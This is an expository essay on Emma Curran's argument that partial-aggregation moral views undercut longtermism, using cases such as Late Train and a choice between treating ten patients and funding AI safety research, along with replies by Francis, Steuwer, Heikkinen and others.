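# Emma Curran's argument that limits on aggregation undercut longtermism and catastrophic-risk priority

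## One man's life against a trainload of delays: the moral view behind the argument

Longtermism is the view that we often have compelling moral reason to choose what most improves the prospects of people in the very far future, a thousand or even a hundred thousand years from now. In *Longtermism and aggregation* (2025), the Oxford philosopher Emma Curran argues that longtermism conflicts with another view many people find natural, that there are limits on adding up many people's small claims to outweigh one person's large claim. A claim (Curran mostly says "complaint") is a person's moral call on our help, and it is stronger the more our choice affects that person's wellbeing. Most attempts to shape the far future change any one person's chances only slightly. They therefore generate, in her words, "extremely weak claims of assistance from future people", and anyone who accepts the limits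 on adding up claims should usually help people in urgent need now. On such views, she argues, we have no duty to put the far future ahead of those people, and in many cases we are not permitted to.

The argument first appeared in October 2022 as *Longtermism, aggregation, and catastrophic risk*, working paper 18-2022 of the Global Priorities Institute at Oxford, when Curran was at Cambridge. The journal version came out in *Philosophy and Phenomenological Research* in March 2025. It keeps her central case, a choice between treating ten dying patients and funding AI safety research, and adds a section of objections and replies, but drops a useful example about doses of medicine. Curran's related chapter, *Longtermism and the Complaints of Future People*, focuses on one moral theory, contractualism. It appears in *Essays on Longtermism* (2025), edited by Hilary Greaves, Jacob Barrett and David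 Thorstad.

### The argument from expected value

Longtermists start from the number of people who could live in the future. In *The case for strong longtermism* (2021), Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill put the expected number at 100 trillion on their most cautious estimate. This assumes that humanity never leaves Earth and lasts a million years, about as long as a typical mammal species, with ten billion lives in each century. The Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* of their paper reaches the same number from a 0.1% chance that humanity survives the billion years until Earth becomes uninhabitable. Curran reports a quadrillion as the pair's more reasonable figure, but their main estimate in 2021 was much higher, at a trillion trillion.

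If 100 trillion people are yet to live, cutting the risk of extinction by even a millionth of one percentage point does as much expected good as saving a million lives. Greaves and MacAskill compare work on AI safety with insecticide-treated bed nets, which save a life for about $4,000, or 0.025 lives per $100. On their most cautious population estimate, $100 of AI safety work does as much good as saving 100 lives. They admit that they have no hard quantitative evidence for the AI figure.

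Other critics dispute such sums, but Curran grants that long-term projects usually do the most good in expectation. She asks whether it follows that we ought to choose them, or even that we are permitted to. She argues against Greaves and MacAskill's view that the duty follows on any plausible moral theory, including theories on which morality involves more than producing the best outcome.

### Late Train

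Her doubts begin with an imagined case. A bystander sees an unconscious man lying on the track ahead of a large driverless train. Beside her is a lever that works as a remote brake. If she pulls it, the man lives and all the passengers are somewhat late. If she leaves it alone, the train kills him. Curran takes it as clear that the bystander must pull the lever, and that she must pull it however many passengers there are. (Lateness costs each of them a little inconvenience and nothing more: there is no surgeon on board hurrying to a patient.)

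If we crudely count a half-hour delay as half an hour of lost life, and the man has fifty years left, then about 880,000 passengers together lose as much as he does. With more than that on board, letting him die would prevent the greater total harm.

Philosophers disagree about where this reasoning goes wrong. Some deny that any number of delays is worse than a death. Curran leaves this reply aside, partly because she finds such accounts implausible, though she thinks much of her argument would carry over to them. On the view she adopts, the man's death may be the better outcome if there are enough passengers, but it would still be wrong to let him die. The mistake was to add up the passengers' claims against a delay and weigh the total against his claim against death. If the right act here can differ from the one with the best outcome, a longtermist needs more than a very large expected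 value to establish a duty.

The verdict in Late Train is itself a reason to limit aggregation, the adding up of different people's claims. Curran also appeals to the separateness of persons, an idea she takes from John Rawls and Robert Nozick. Each passenger suffers only one delay, so no one has a single huge claim against all the lateness. Her third reason, drawn from Frances Kamm, is respect. Weighing the passengers' inconvenience at all when a man is about to die seems to make light of what he stands to lose. Philosophers disagree about whether respect requires us to keep the small claims out of our thinking entirely or only to avoid acting on them.

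### When we may add up claims

Under full aggregation, we add up every claim and choose the option that satisfies the greatest total, so enough late passengers outweigh the man. Under a view with no aggregation, we compare claims in pairs and generally satisfy the strongest single claim, so the man wins however many passengers are delayed. Curran notes in the working paper that defenders of this view still have ways to explain why we should save the larger group when everyone faces the same harm.

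But it seems wrong never to add up claims. Suppose that we can save either one person from death or ten people from quadriplegia. It seems right to count the ten people's claims together, even though each of them faces something less bad than death. If we could only compare claims one against one, we would have to save the one person, even if the ten were ten thousand. Partial aggregation is an attempt to keep the verdicts in both this case and the train case. It allows us to add up claims against a stronger competing claim only if each is strong enough compared with it, and philosophers call such claims relevant. A claim to be saved from quadriplegia is relevant to a claim to be saved from death, but a claim to be spared half an hour's delay is not.

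The most influential version comes from Alex Voorhoeve, who calls it Aggregate Relevant Claims. His procedure, as he gives it in *Why One Should Count only Claims with which One Can Sympathize* (2015), has five steps:

1. Everyone whose wellbeing is at stake has a claim.
2. Claims compete when we cannot satisfy them all.
3. A claim is stronger the more our help would raise the person's wellbeing, and the worse off the person would be without it.
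4. A claim is relevant if and only if it is strong enough relative to the strongest competing claim.
5. We should choose the option that satisfies the greatest sum of relevant claims, each weighted by its strength.

In Late Train, step 4 excludes the passengers' claims before any claims are counted, leaving only the man's. The claims of the ten people facing quadriplegia pass step 4 and prevail at step 5.

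To decide which claims are strong enough to count, Voorhoeve starts with what people may do for themselves. Someone may avert his own paraplegia rather than cure a stranger's terminal illness, though the sacrifice would be admirable, but he may not let the stranger die to spare himself a headache. We can therefore sympathise with a person who presses a claim to be spared paraplegia when a stranger's life is at stake, but not with one who presses a claim to be spared a headache. Only claims with which we can sympathise in this way are added together.

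Many people share these verdicts. Voorhoeve reports an online survey of 532 people, mainly philosophy students at the London School of Economics and members of a European philosophy mailing list. In the survey, 63.9% said that enough cases of paraplegia could take priority over one young adult's life, while no number of mild headaches could. Another 31.2% would save the life in both cases, and only 4.1% gave the full aggregationist's answers. People interested in aggregation were probably overrepresented, as Voorhoeve says, so the exact shares mean little. Still, the results suggest that the reaction to Late Train is not limited to a few theorists.

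The reasons for partial aggregation are less tidy than its verdicts. No one person experiences ten quadriplegias or 880,000 delays, so the separateness of persons, taken strictly, would forbid adding up claims in both cases. A partial aggregationist has to appeal to respect, or to something like Voorhoeve's sympathy, to explain which claims can be added up. This matters for Curran because the claims she wants to exclude are claims against death, though a very improbable one, and people's views about headaches and late trains do not settle what they should think about such claims.

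In *On limited aggregation* (2017), Patrick Tomlin points out that the standard examples set two groups against each other and give everyone within a group the same claim. When a group mixes strong and weak claims, it becomes unclear which claim is the "strongest competing" one. Curran's central case has the same simple form as those examples, so this problem does not affect it. However, Voorhoeve considers only choices whose results are certain, and nobody can be certain about the far future. To apply the procedure there, Curran needs a way to measure claims under risk.

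### Claims under risk

Philosophers measure such claims either ex ante or ex post. On the ex ante view, a person's claim depends on how much an act changes that particular person's expected wellbeing, judged before anyone knows the outcome. On the ex post view, claims depend on the harms that someone would suffer in each possible outcome. A claim belongs to whoever fits a description, such as "the person who would die if not treated", and who that is may depend on the outcome. The less the act changes the chance of the harm, the more we discount the claim.

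Curran illustrates the difference with Dose Distribution, an example she adapts from Norman Daniels and includes only in the working paper. We have five doses of a medicine. Bernard has a deadly disease. All five doses would almost certainly cure him, and without them he will almost certainly die. Five other people (Caspar, Donald, Elizabeth, Frances and Gerald) do not have the disease yet, but exactly one of them will get it, and nobody knows which. One dose each would protect them all.

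Ex ante, Bernard has a claim against near-certain death, while each of the five has a claim against a one-in-five risk of death. Compared one to one, Bernard's claim is nearly five times as strong as any of theirs, so he gets the medicine. Ex post, the person who would die without the vaccine has a claim as strong as Bernard's. We don't know who that person is, but we know there is one, so the two options are tied.

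The distinction makes no difference to a full aggregationist in this case, because five claims, each worth one-fifth of a death, add up to one death. It matters once we limit aggregation. A partial aggregationist who measures claims ex ante must first decide whether a one-in-five risk of death is relevant to a near-certain death. Bernard's claim wins unless the smaller risk is relevant, in which case the five claims together roughly equal his.

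Curran also changes the risk that the five face, to show how the ex post discount works. In one variant there is only a 60% chance that exactly one of them will fall ill. In another, each has a separate one-in-five chance, so that anything from none to all five of them could die. The strongest ex post claim then depends on the chance that at least one person dies, the next on the chance that at least two do, and so on down. Worked out as shares of a full claim against death, and assuming that the five are equally exposed, the claims are these:

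| Without the vaccine | Each person's claim ex ante | Claims ex post |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly one of the five dies | 20% | One, at full strength |
| 60% chance that exactly one dies | 12% | One, at 60% |
| Each has a separate one-in-five chance of dying | 20% | Five, at about 67%, 26%, 6%, 0.7% and 0.03% |

The top and bottom rows have the same expected number of deaths, one, and the same ex ante claims, but they look quite different ex post. How a risk is distributed across possible outcomes can change the strength of people's claims even when the expected number of deaths stays the same.

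Claims can be measured ex ante or ex post, and either measure can be combined with no aggregation or partial aggregation, which gives four theories. Curran argues against longtermism on all four. A longtermist who dislikes the result on the ex ante view therefore cannot avoid it simply by moving to the ex post view. Curran does allow that some long-term projects pass on the ex post view, namely those we can reasonably expect to prevent a comparable harm.

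The article's argument requires only limits on aggregation, whatever theory they come from, so rejecting contractualism is not enough to answer it. Contractualism is T. M. Scanlon's theory that an act is right if it is permitted by principles that no one could reasonably reject. As Curran explains in the chapter, people may object to a principle only because of what it does to them, and we must weigh their objections one at a time. In that form, contractualism allows no aggregation at all, and it is just one of the views that limit aggregation.

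### What Curran grants

Curran grants the longtermist several points that another critic would dispute. The most important concerns the non-identity problem, which Derek Parfit made famous. What we do now affects who meets whom and when they have children, and so which people will ever exist. Someone born into a world we have damaged may still have a life worth living. Had we acted better, she would never have been born, so it is hard to see how we have made her worse off. On this reasoning, future people seem to have no claim to our help grounded in their wellbeing. Curran assumes that they do have such claims, just as living people do. In the chapter, she also holds the number of future people fixed. Philosophers who think in terms of claims have often supposed that our duties to the future depend largely on solving the non-identity problem. If Curran is right, solving it would do little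 for the longtermist, because future people's claims would still be weak.

Her argument also doesn't affect any prudential reason we may have to care for the far future, meaning one based on our own interest. It targets the case from beneficence, which is based on the good we could do for others.

Curran does not discount future lives. She counts a death in ten thousand years as much as a death tomorrow, and in the working paper she says that the weakness of future people's claims has nothing to do with their "future-ness". Their claims are weak because we are, as she writes in the article, "just not terribly good at bringing about far-future outcomes with much certainty".

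## Ten patients or AI research: judging by each person's chances

Curran builds her argument around a choice she calls Catastrophic Risk. Arthur, a philanthropist, can afford to fund only one of two projects. He could pay to treat ten patients. Without the treatment all ten will certainly die, and with it all ten will almost certainly live. Or he could fund AI security research. A country of 100 million people faces a one-in-a-million risk of a fatal AI catastrophe within their lifetimes, and Arthur's advisers tell him his donation would cut the risk to five in ten million.

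In expectation, 100 of these people die without the donation and 50 die with it. The research therefore saves 50 lives in expectation, 40 more than the treatment. But it lowers any one citizen's chance of dying in the catastrophe by only 0.0000005, or one in two million. Tomi Francis (2024) reports in *Aggregating Small Risks of Serious Harms* that the United States has roughly one fatal injury for every ten million car trips. Arthur's donation would thus reduce each citizen's risk of death about as much as skipping five car trips.

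The 100 million are alive now, but Curran uses them as stand-ins for far-future people, whose prospects we can also usually improve only slightly. It doesn't matter for this purpose that the 100 million face a low risk to begin with. An asteroid might pose a much larger threat, but each person's claim to our efforts would still be weak if those efforts barely changed the odds.

### Comparing claims one at a time

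On the ex ante view, the strength of a person's claim depends on their own prospects. Each patient stands to gain nearly all of his remaining life. Each citizen stands to gain one two-millionth of that, assuming everyone has about the same amount of life left. So each patient's claim is about two million times as strong as any citizen's.

If we allow no aggregation, we compare claims in pairs. The patient has the stronger claim in every comparison, so Arthur must pay for the treatment. This would be true even in a country of 100 trillion people, where the research would save 50 million lives in expectation, because each added claim would be as weak as the rest.

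In her chapter on contractualism, Curran uses a starker case, Chancy Treatment. A cheap pill would remove a 0.005% risk of fatal disease from each of 100 million people, saving 5,000 lives in expectation. The same resources could pay for an expensive cure for one man who already has the disease. If we judge the case ex ante and without aggregation, we should cure the one man.

Partial aggregation leads to the same verdict only if the tiny claims are irrelevant. If they are relevant, we may add them up. The 100 million claims, each at one two-millionth strength, then equal 50 full claims against death and easily outweigh the ten patients' claims.

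In the 2019 version of their paper, Greaves and MacAskill objected to disregarding small claims. They pointed out that people sometimes have a duty to vote, join a protest or fight in a just war, although each such act brings only a tiny expected benefit to any other person. Karri Heikkinen (2022), in *Strong Longtermism and the Challenge from Anti-Aggregative Moral Views*, replies that small benefits become irrelevant only when they compete with something much weightier. You may well have a duty to vote, but not if voting means leaving someone to die. Likewise, the citizens' claims would give Arthur a good reason to fund the research if no one were dying.

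### Why the tiny claims might not count

Curran notes that philosophers have said little about how to test claims for relevance. She suggests returning to the reasons for limiting aggregation. If adding up the citizens' claims conflicts with those reasons, we have grounds to leave the claims out.

She starts with the separateness of persons. Nobody will experience the sum of 100 million small changes in prospects, just as no passenger in Late Train suffers all the lateness. If we look only at prospects and ignore the deaths that might follow, no one person holds the combined claim. But the same is true of the ten cases of quadriplegia, so this point alone can't show that the citizens' claims are irrelevant.

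Curran also thinks that it seems disrespectful to bring up a minuscule risk of death when someone else faces a large one. Francis disagrees. In his example, we can either save 100 Texans from certain death or remove a one-in-ten-thousand risk that eight million New Yorkers will all be killed, which would save 800 lives in expectation. He says that someone who protects the New Yorkers may be making a mistake but isn't being disrespectful to the Texans. This seems right. Setting a headache against a stranger's death is insulting because a headache is trivial even to the person who has it, whereas the New Yorkers risk the same kind of loss that the Texans face.

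Curran's argument therefore depends mostly on the remaining ground, which builds on the limited self-concern that Voorhoeve allows. People may put their own interests somewhat ahead of strangers', but they may not put avoiding a headache ahead of saving a stranger's life. Curran applies the same limit to people who compete for help. Pressing my claim could deprive someone else of help, which is permissible if I stand to lose somewhat less than she does, but not if I stand to lose far less. If I may not press the claim myself, a third party shouldn't count it on my behalf.

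Curran turns this into what she calls the Sacrifice Test. Suppose one person can spare another some harm only by bearing a lesser harm himself. A claim against the lesser harm is relevant to a claim against the greater one only if he is permitted to refuse. This condition is necessary but not sufficient, so a claim that passes the test might still be irrelevant for another reason.

### Harry and the choking child

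To apply the test to risks, Curran imagines a case called Risky Rescue. Harry sees a child choking on a sweet across the road. Nobody else is around, and the child can't dislodge the sweet herself. If he does nothing, she will probably suffocate. The road is fairly dangerous and visibility is poor. Harry can't see any vehicles, but if he crosses, there is a very small chance that one will appear and kill him.

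Curran expects most people to say that Harry must cross. If he must, he is not permitted to refuse a tiny risk of death when taking it would save someone else from a large one. The claim to avoid the tiny risk therefore fails the Sacrifice Test. She concludes that the citizens' claims in Catastrophic Risk are to the patients' claims what headaches are to death, so Arthur is not allowed to add up the citizens' claims.

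Some people who accept this verdict might react differently to a more abstract case, in which Harry could stop the choking only by entering a lottery with a small chance of death. Curran isn't sure that she shares their reaction. Where the two cases prompt different reactions, she would give more weight to how people handle risk in everyday situations, especially if we want a theory we can use in practice. It would be odd if Harry had to accept a risk from a car but could refuse the same risk from a lottery. But everyday cases bring in other considerations. Harry is the only person who can help the child choking in front of him, and some of his duty may come from that rather than from his risk being small.

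The harder problem is that only one person takes a risk when Harry crosses the road. Imagine that the ten patients could be saved only if each of 100 million people ran a separate one-in-two-million risk of death. Considered individually, none of them could justify refusing, yet about 50 people would die to save ten. The Sacrifice Test concerns what each person owes to another. It is a further claim that someone choosing for everyone involved should ignore the 50 deaths.

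### One named man or 800 strangers

Francis objects to that step with a case called Identified vs Statistical Lives. A lottery will pick 800 of eight million New Yorkers at random to be killed. We can save either those 800 or Ted, a Californian who will otherwise certainly die. Ex ante, each New Yorker has a claim against only a one-in-ten-thousand risk of death. If such claims are irrelevant to Ted's, we should save Ted and let 800 people die.

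Francis finds this plainly false, and it is hard to disagree. We know that 800 of the New Yorkers won't be fine, even though we don't know which ones, so it doesn't help to say that each of them probably will be.

A defender of Curran might point to the size of the risk. One in ten thousand is 200 times the risk that Arthur could remove for each citizen, so perhaps a New Yorker could refuse to run a risk that large for Ted's sake. But the risk is smaller in Francis's second case, where a lottery will kill one trillion of the quintillion people in the Andromeda galaxy. Each person faces a one-in-a-million risk, and we can either prevent the deaths or save Ted's left hand. The same reasoning seems to favour saving the hand.

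Korbinian Rüger's *On Ex Ante Contractualism* (2018) raises a related objection. A villain has put 26 hostages in separate glass boxes, one of ordinary glass and 25 of extra-heavy glass. We must choose whether he shoots at the ordinary box, killing the hostage inside, or at the other 25, whose occupants will survive with lasting disfigurement. On a scale where death is 0 and full health is 10, disfigurement leaves a person at 9.5. If we can see that Zeta is in the ordinary box, her claim is by far the strongest, and we should save her.

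Now suppose that the boxes are opaque and nobody knows who is where. Each hostage has an expected wellbeing of about 9.6 if the villain shoots at the ordinary box and about 9.5 if he shoots at the others. Letting the hostage in the ordinary box die is now in everyone's interest ex ante. Rüger doesn't understand why making the boxes opaque should make such a difference.

Rüger criticises the philosopher Johann Frick, who argues for judging by each person's chances. Frick imagines a virus that will kill a million children unless we vaccinate them. The first vaccine would save every child but paralyse one of each child's legs. The second would give each child a separate 99.9% chance of surviving unharmed and a 0.1% chance of dying. If Ann were the only child, we would surely choose the second. If life with a paralysed leg rates 8 out of 10, as Rüger supposes, her expected wellbeing is 9.99 with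 the second vaccine and 8 with the first. The second vaccine is also best for each of the other children, so Frick would give it to them all, even though about 1,000 would die.

Frick also accepts that we should sometimes save statistical lives at the expense of an identified one. He is a pluralist who treats individual claims, measured ex ante, as only one part of morality. Those claims generally favour people like Ted, but we also have reasons to make people better off, whoever they turn out to be, and these reasons can justify helping the 800 New Yorkers instead.

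Francis asks how we should add up these further reasons. As Seth Lazar has pointed out, if we simply sum them, enough headaches will outweigh a death, which is what limits on aggregation were meant to prevent. So the reasons must add up when lives are at stake on both sides, but not when the choice is between headaches and a life. Francis argues that anyone who could spell that out would already have a theory of partial aggregation under risk, and that the 800 would win on that theory. He doesn't see what the ex ante claims would then add.

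Bastian Steuwer's *Contractualism, Complaints, and Risk* (2021) defends the ex ante verdict more directly, after revising the view to distinguish real chance from ignorance. If a gas will kill whichever Californian has a certain gene, that person is already doomed and has a full-strength claim, even if nobody knows who it is. If a truly random process will pick the victim, nobody is doomed yet and everyone has only a weak claim. On this version, Rüger's opaque boxes make no difference, since the hostage in the ordinary box has a full-strength claim either way. Francis's lottery still poses the problem, though, because he makes it truly random.

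Steuwer's own test case is a roulette wheel that will kill ten of California's forty million people at random unless we sacrifice one man's leg. Steuwer would save the leg. He points out that most of us would approve a vaccine that spared all Californians a two-month limp, even if it killed about ten of them at random. We would also save one man's leg before sparing any number of people a temporary limp. If we then put preventing ten random deaths before saving the leg, our priorities are circular, because we put the limps before the deaths, the deaths before the leg, and the leg before the limps.

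He also objects to describing the choice as ten deaths against a leg, because describing it by its results assumes the ex post view. At the time of the decision, the choice is between a leg and forty million very small risks. He argues that each of the forty million would have had to call the man an ambulance to save his leg, even with a one-in-four-million chance that it would skid and kill the caller. This case is very close to Risky Rescue, with a leg at stake instead of a life.

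Francis replies to both arguments. Partial aggregation already leads to circular preferences when no risk is involved, so one more cycle is no special reason to save Ted. Both descriptions are also accurate. If we save Ted, eight million people will have faced small risks, and 800 people will be dead. We can appeal to the 800 deaths without begging the question.

Francis has the stronger case here, although his reply about circles is a little too quick, since a second embarrassing feature still counts against a view that already has one. In *Why Contractualism Cannot Accept Equal Treatment for Equal Statistical Loss*, Zameska offers the other side a further argument. Contractualists owe justification to actual people, so the standpoint of someone we know to exist should take priority over one that may belong to nobody. That explains why a contractualist might favour identified victims, but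 it helps much less with the 800, because we know there will be 800 of them. Francis concludes that even a small risk of death is relevant to a certain death, in which case Arthur should fund the research.

Even defenders of the ex ante view accept that large enough numbers can decide whom we should save. Frick holds that the reasons to make people better off can outweigh individual claims. Steuwer compares the one man's claim to a right, which we may override to prevent a catastrophe, and accepts that we should save the statistical victims instead if there are enough of them.

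Frick's pluralism is hard to use against longtermism, because longtermists hope to help so many people. Heikkinen sees this difficulty. In his example, a donor can give $1 million in cash to about a thousand very poor households, or give it to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI research group, for a tiny chance of helping an enormous number of future people. For Frick's pluralism to favor the households, Heikkinen has to stipulate that the AI donation does more expected good, but not overwhelmingly more. Longtermists think the difference is overwhelming. Curran's defenders can answer that Francis's 800 New Yorkers will certainly die, whereas Arthur's catastrophe will almost certainly never happen, but that answer depends on looking at outcomes as well as each person's chances.

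### Money left in trust

So far the future people's claims have been weak because our help is so unlikely to reach them. Curran allows that some projects, such as leaving money in trust, might affect the far future with high probability, and she says her argument doesn't apply to such projects.

Heikkinen's paper, which came out three months before Curran's working paper, shows that they may still lose. In its example, Lisa has $1 million from a will that requires her to spend it on medical treatment in the United States. She can either save one person's life now or set up a foundation that, with careful investment, will run for hundreds of years and treat at least a million people for minor ailments. The foundation doesn't rely on a small chance of success, but each future patient has a claim only to treatment for a minor ailment, so anyone who limits aggregation must save the one life.

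Greaves and MacAskill could reply that their view doesn't cover Lisa's case, since the later version of their paper deals mainly with donors who are free to support any cause. Heikkinen accepts that it may not, but says he uses the case to illustrate a point about aggregation. The point holds for any reliable project that benefits each person only a little, and he suggests that spreading good values or improving people's reasoning might be such projects.

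To compete with saving a dying patient, a long-term project has to be likely to work and do a lot for each person it reaches. A foundation that reliably cured serious illnesses could qualify under partial aggregation. Heikkinen doubts that we will find many such projects, because we are usually less sure of larger far-future benefits.

He even suggests that the survival of humanity may resemble Lisa's foundation. If coming into existence benefits a person, the benefit is plausibly smaller than that of escaping extreme poverty, so preventing extinction would bring moderate benefits to a vast number of people. This suggestion goes well beyond Curran's argument, which concerns people whose lives are at risk and leaves aside the value of creating new ones. It also depends on a comparison that many philosophers would reject, because they deny that coming into existence can benefit anyone.

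Heikkinen raises one more doubt about sure benefits but leaves it open. Suppose a trust is certain to cure a fatal disease 500 years from now. We could describe this as a large benefit to the particular people who will then be ill. But nobody can yet say who they will be, so we could also describe it as a tiny chance of being cured for each of a vast number of possible people. On the second description, even a certain cure creates only weak claims ex ante, and Curran's exemption would help only those who measure claims ex post.

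## The same choice when everyone dies or no one does

A longtermist who accepts some limit on aggregation could give up the ex ante view and measure claims ex post. It would then not matter that nobody can name the person a project would save, and the claims of the 800 New Yorkers picked by lottery would easily outweigh Ted's.

Curran thinks the ex post view has serious problems of its own. It can make us too averse to risk, and it can forbid what is in everyone's interest beforehand. In a standard example that Francis repeats, a vaccine would protect 100 million children from a serious but non-fatal disease, while giving each child a separate one-in-a-million risk of death. If the disease is bad enough to outweigh that risk, every child has better prospects with the vaccine. But about 100 children will die from it, and if the disease is too minor to count against a death, the ex post view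 requires us to leave all 100 million unprotected. Francis finds this objection persuasive but not decisive, because the vaccine turns out not to be in the interests of the children it kills.

Her main reply to the longtermist, though, is that the ex post view doesn't support Arthur's AI research either.

### Fifty deaths or 100 million

Suppose each of the 100 million citizens runs a separate risk of dying because of AI. About 100 of them will die without Arthur's donation and about 50 with it, and the number he saves will almost always be between 30 and 70. His donation hardly changes the chance that at least one citizen dies, since someone almost certainly will either way. But it cuts the chance that at least 75 die from over 99% to under 0.1%. "The 75th person to die" therefore has a nearly full-strength claim, and so do more than twenty others. Curran simplifies this to fifty claims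 against death. These compete with the patients' ten claims, so they can justify funding the research.

However, an AI catastrophe wouldn't kill people independently. If it happened, it would kill all 100 million, and otherwise it would kill nobody. The average is fifty deaths, but no possible outcome contains fifty. Curran says that pandemics, global warming and most other risks that longtermists want to reduce wouldn't kill people independently either.

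Each of the 100 million people who would die in the worst case now has an ex post claim against death. Arthur's donation lowers the probability of that case by only five in ten million, so Curran discounts each claim by 99.99995%, to one two-millionth of a full claim. This is exactly the strength of each citizen's ex ante claim. If we compare claims one at a time, any patient's claim still outweighs any citizen's.

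Steuwer had already described this effect with three cases in which forty million Californians are put at risk. In the first, a giant roulette wheel will kill exactly one of them at random. In the second, each has a separate gun pointed at them, with a one-in-forty-million chance of firing. In the third, a gas has a one-in-forty-million chance of turning toxic and killing everyone. Each person's risk is the same in each case, and the expected number of deaths is always one. But the strongest ex post claim has its full strength with the wheel, about 63% of it with the guns and one forty-millionth of it with the gas.

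Some readers have wondered why an "ex post" view involves probabilities at all. In an Effective Altruism Forum discussion below a summary of the Global Priorities Institute working paper, the philosopher Richard Y. Chappell asked why the verdict shouldn't depend on what actually happens, since either 100 million people die or none do. Another commenter, defending the paper, replied that everyone has a claim because everyone might die, but that we have to discount these claims because that outcome is unlikely. Without the discount, the commenter argued, we couldn't relieve a horrid migraine if doing so created a one-in-100-billion chance of killing a bystander. Chappell guessed that the aim was a view that can guide action, and the commenter agreed, since waiting to see what happens doesn't help anyone decide. The name "ex post" is therefore a little misleading, because the view assesses choices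 before their outcomes are known.

### Why Curran won't add the claims up

Curran says that a partial aggregationist may not add up the citizens' claims either, for much the same reasons as on the ex ante view.

She imagines Arthur explaining his choice to the ten patients. If the citizens' risks were independent, he could say that treating the ten would have left fifty other people to die. With a correlated risk he can't say this, because he is almost certain that nobody else would have died. She thinks that without that justification, it seems disrespectful to weigh such heavily discounted claims against the patients' claims.

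Curran again appeals to the separateness of persons. When the risks are independent, every two million of the citizens' small claims correspond to about one death that a real person will suffer. When the risk is correlated, Arthur doesn't expect anyone to suffer the harm that the combined claim represents. The claims also fail the Sacrifice Test, since I may not let someone die to avoid raising my own risk of death by five in ten million.

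From this, Curran concludes more generally that an expected value has no moral importance in itself. It matters only so far as it tracks what we can reasonably expect to happen, because that is what we can appeal to when we justify our actions. In the working paper, Curran presents this as a reason to reject what Steuwer calls Equal Treatment for Equal Statistical Loss. Under this principle, we should treat two cases alike if they have the same expected losses and differ only in how those losses are spread across possible outcomes.

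Steuwer thinks giving up the principle counts against the ex post view. A death is just as bad for the person who dies however many others die, so it's hard to see why it should count for less when it would be part of a catastrophe. The ex post view also becomes biased against statistical lives, the same bias its defenders dislike in the ex ante view.

It is also unclear when we can "reasonably expect" to save a life. Suppose the AI risk strikes village by village, so that either everyone in a village dies or no one does. Each citizen's risk stays the same, and the research still saves 50 lives in expectation. With 50 people in each village, the research has a 63% chance of saving at least one village. With 1,000 in each, the chance is about 5%. If the whole country is one village, the chance is 0.00005%.

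Curran doesn't say where along this scale the citizens' claims stop counting. That alone doesn't defeat her argument, since partial aggregationists already accept a blurry line between relevant and irrelevant harms. The more serious worry is that as the villages grow, nothing changes for any individual citizen except how their fate is connected to other people's.

### The flight path over the island

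Curran discounts claims first and then asks whether they are relevant. Kacper Kowalczyk suggested to her that a longtermist could reverse the order. Before discounting, each citizen has a claim against death, just as a patient does, so the citizen's claim is relevant. All 100 million claims would then count, and after discounting they would together weigh as much as about fifty claims against certain death.

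Curran replies with the example of a proposed flight path over a remote island where one person lives. The new route would make many flights much shorter, with a tiny chance of a plane falling on the islander. Surely we may open the route. But if we judge relevance before discounting, the islander has a full claim against death, and the passengers' claims to a shorter journey are irrelevant beside it. We could then never impose any risk of death, however small, for a lesser benefit.

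This is a good objection to simply reversing the order. But the trouble on the island arises because an improbable death excludes everyone else's claims. For the research to be chosen, the citizens' claims only have to be counted alongside the patients' claims, without excluding them. Francis proposes a theory that counts an improbable death without letting it exclude lesser harms, and such a theory could support both the flight path and the research.

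### Francis's three lotteries

Francis starts from the choice between 100 doomed Texans and eight million New Yorkers who each face a small risk of death, which he calls Deaths vs Risks of Death. As with Arthur's citizens, either all the New Yorkers will die or none will, and the usual ex ante and ex post views both favour the Texans. Francis rejects both, the ex ante view mainly because of Ted and the 800.

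He argues that the ex post view violates the separateness of persons, which he takes to impose two conditions. The first is that only individuals have claims. The second, which he calls the Individualist Restriction on Claims, is that neither the strength nor the relevance of a person's claim can depend on how many equally strong claims it competes with, or on whether we could satisfy it together with other people's claims. This restriction still allows us to add up claims once we have judged them one by one.

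He also assumes that a broken finger is irrelevant to near-certain death, though 99 million broken fingers do more total harm than one death. The argument then goes as follows:

1. In Unfair Lottery, Ted alone has to enter a lottery, and he holds 99 million of its 100 million tickets. If one of his numbers comes up, he dies. We can stop the lottery or save 99 million other people from a broken finger. Ted faces a 99% risk of death, so we must stop the lottery.
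2. In Fair Lottery, 99 million people hold one ticket each. The chance that someone will die is still 99%, so the ex post view treats this case like the last one and tells us to stop the lottery. The claims against broken fingers must therefore be irrelevant.
3. In Single-Person Fair Lottery, only Bill enters, with one ticket. We may surely prevent the broken fingers and let Bill run a one-in-100-million risk. After all, we may drive someone with a broken finger to hospital, even though this puts pedestrians at a small risk. The claims against broken fingers are therefore relevant here.
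4. By the Individualist Restriction, Bill's claim is no stronger when other people enter the lottery too. If a broken finger is relevant to one such claim, it remains relevant when there are 99 million of them.
5. The claims against broken fingers are therefore relevant in Fair Lottery, which contradicts step 2.

Michael Otsuka's work suggests a possible reply. In Fair Lottery, a real person will almost certainly die, and perhaps that person has a strong claim now, though we don't know who it is. Francis asks us to suppose that it will be Bill, and that he would hold the same winning ticket if he entered alone. If his claim would be strong even then, our duty depends on a draw we can't foresee, so we can't use the theory to decide what to do. If his claim would be strong only if others entered too, its strength depends on their taking part.

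An ex post theorist could instead say that someone has the strong claim but there is no fact yet about who. Francis replies that Bill definitely has no strong claim when he enters alone, so he definitely has none in Fair Lottery. The same is true of every other entrant, so nobody has the strong claim.

On Francis's view, the claim can't belong to "the person who loses most", whoever that turns out to be, because no entrant faces a 99% risk. He says that when everyone has the same information, the claims we assign must match people's own assessments of their risks, since we are supposed to see the choice through each person's eyes. He leaves open what to do when some people know more than others.

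The argument depends on the Individualist Restriction, as Francis acknowledges. An ex post theorist can reject the restriction, but then needs another explanation of why many headaches can't outweigh a death. On its own, this part of the argument does little to weaken Curran's objection, because if the ex post view is false, longtermists can't use it to answer her.

### How a small risk can count

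Francis threatens Curran's argument by combining the Individualist Restriction with the case of Ted and the 800. He argues that if we should save the 800, it is because the New Yorkers' claims are relevant, though each faces only a one-in-ten-thousand risk. Each claim would still be relevant if only one New Yorker were in the lottery. It must also be relevant if the risks are linked so that all eight million die or none do, because linking them doesn't change any individual's prospects. He concludes that a small risk of death is relevant to certain death, whether or not it is correlated with other people's risks.

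Curran thanks Francis for comments in her 2025 article but doesn't address this argument. She could agree with Steuwer that we should save Ted. Or she could reject the Individualist Restriction and base her case on respect and the verdict in Late Train, but that would make it harder for her to appeal to the separateness of persons.

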